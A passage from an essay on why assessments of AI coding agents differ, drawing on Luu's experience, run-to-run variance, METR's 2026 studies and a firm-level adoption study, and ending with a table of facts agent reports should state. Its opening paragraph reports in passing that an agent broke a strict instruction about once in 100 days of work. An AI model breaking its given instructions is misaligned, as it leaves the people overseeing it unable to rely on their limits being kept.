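Luu thinks many arguments about agents happen because people need different things from them. An agent that solves a serious open problem once in 100 attempts is very valuable to a mathematician, while an agent that does one good code review in 100 is useless. In Luu's experience, an agent broke any given strict instruction about once in 100 days of work, which is fine for somebody who runs ten agents and reviews their code, but not for somebody who runs a thousand and reviews nothing.

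Other people try an approach that can't work, such as continuing one long, confused conversation, and conclude that nobody can do the task. Luu adds that sceptics have reasons to doubt, since exaggerated claims spread further than careful ones and often come from people with money at stake.

Chance can also mislead people when a test is run only a few times. Luu tested "caveman mode", which makes an agent write very briefly to save tokens, on a task that involved speeding up code. It cut the average cost by 69% over two runs, from $40.38 to $12.45, but by 26% over 50 runs. He also compared several GPT models and settings on the same task. The best made the code run 1.055 times as fast on average and the worst 0.986 times, a gap of 0.069. But repeated runs of a single setting had a standard deviation of 0.075. If the results for both settings varied that much and followed a bell curve, one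 run of each would put the worse one ahead about a quarter of the time.

METR's data partly support his point about ways of working. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the tool had made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. People in the same organisation could have had very different experiences with the same tool. Running more agents at once may explain some of the higher figures, but the staff also did different tasks, and METR used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. METR treats the figures as a soft upper bound.

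Surveys cannot show how much of the difference is real. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains, the median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question defined value. Heavier users reported larger gains, perhaps because they are better at using agents or because people who benefit more choose to use them more. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

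That trial is also a problem for Luu's account, because differences in tasks and methods can't explain why the same people, on their own tasks, believed they were faster when they were slower. Luu says the people he trusts judge models by general impressions because benchmarks are so unreliable, but his own figures on chance suggest that impressions from a few runs are unreliable too.

Users may also disagree because they measure different things. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools. They used the companies' normal records, so no developer had to agree to work without AI. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers wrote 30% more code and opened 23% more pull requests, but each one took 10.5 days to review and merge, up from about 7. The increase in finished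 software was not statistically significant. A programmer who sees the extra code and a manager who counts finished features could reach opposite conclusions about the same team.

This study also has a selection problem, because companies chose when to adopt the tools and all used the same analytics service. But it avoids the refusals that undermined METR's second trial.

### What a report should state

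Six facts would let readers correct for much of this selection. The table gives a case from 2026 in which each one mattered.

| Fact | What it tells the reader | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made | How often the agent fails | Google DeepMind's nine solutions came from 353 problems |
| Cost | Whether others could afford the result | Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems cost over $220,000 in total |
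| Human help | Which decisions the agent did not make | Rašić told Claude to use one agent at a time on his browser |
| Tests supplied | How much of the goal people had already defined | Carlini's agents got stuck on Linux until he let them compare their compiler with GCC |
| Code released | Whether outsiders can look for faults | Readers could inspect Cursor's browser, but not Anthropic's operating system |
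| Independent check | Whether the claim survives scrutiny | Nobody could find an earlier solution to problem 728 |

The number of attempts should include early trials and abandoned versions, which people most often leave out. The cost should cover them too, along with the time people spent on instructions and tests. The account of human help should cover design choices and priorities as well as code.

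Reports of failure need the same facts, plus the model, its settings and the date. The abstract of METR's first paper gave the models and dates, but Sina's headline left them out.
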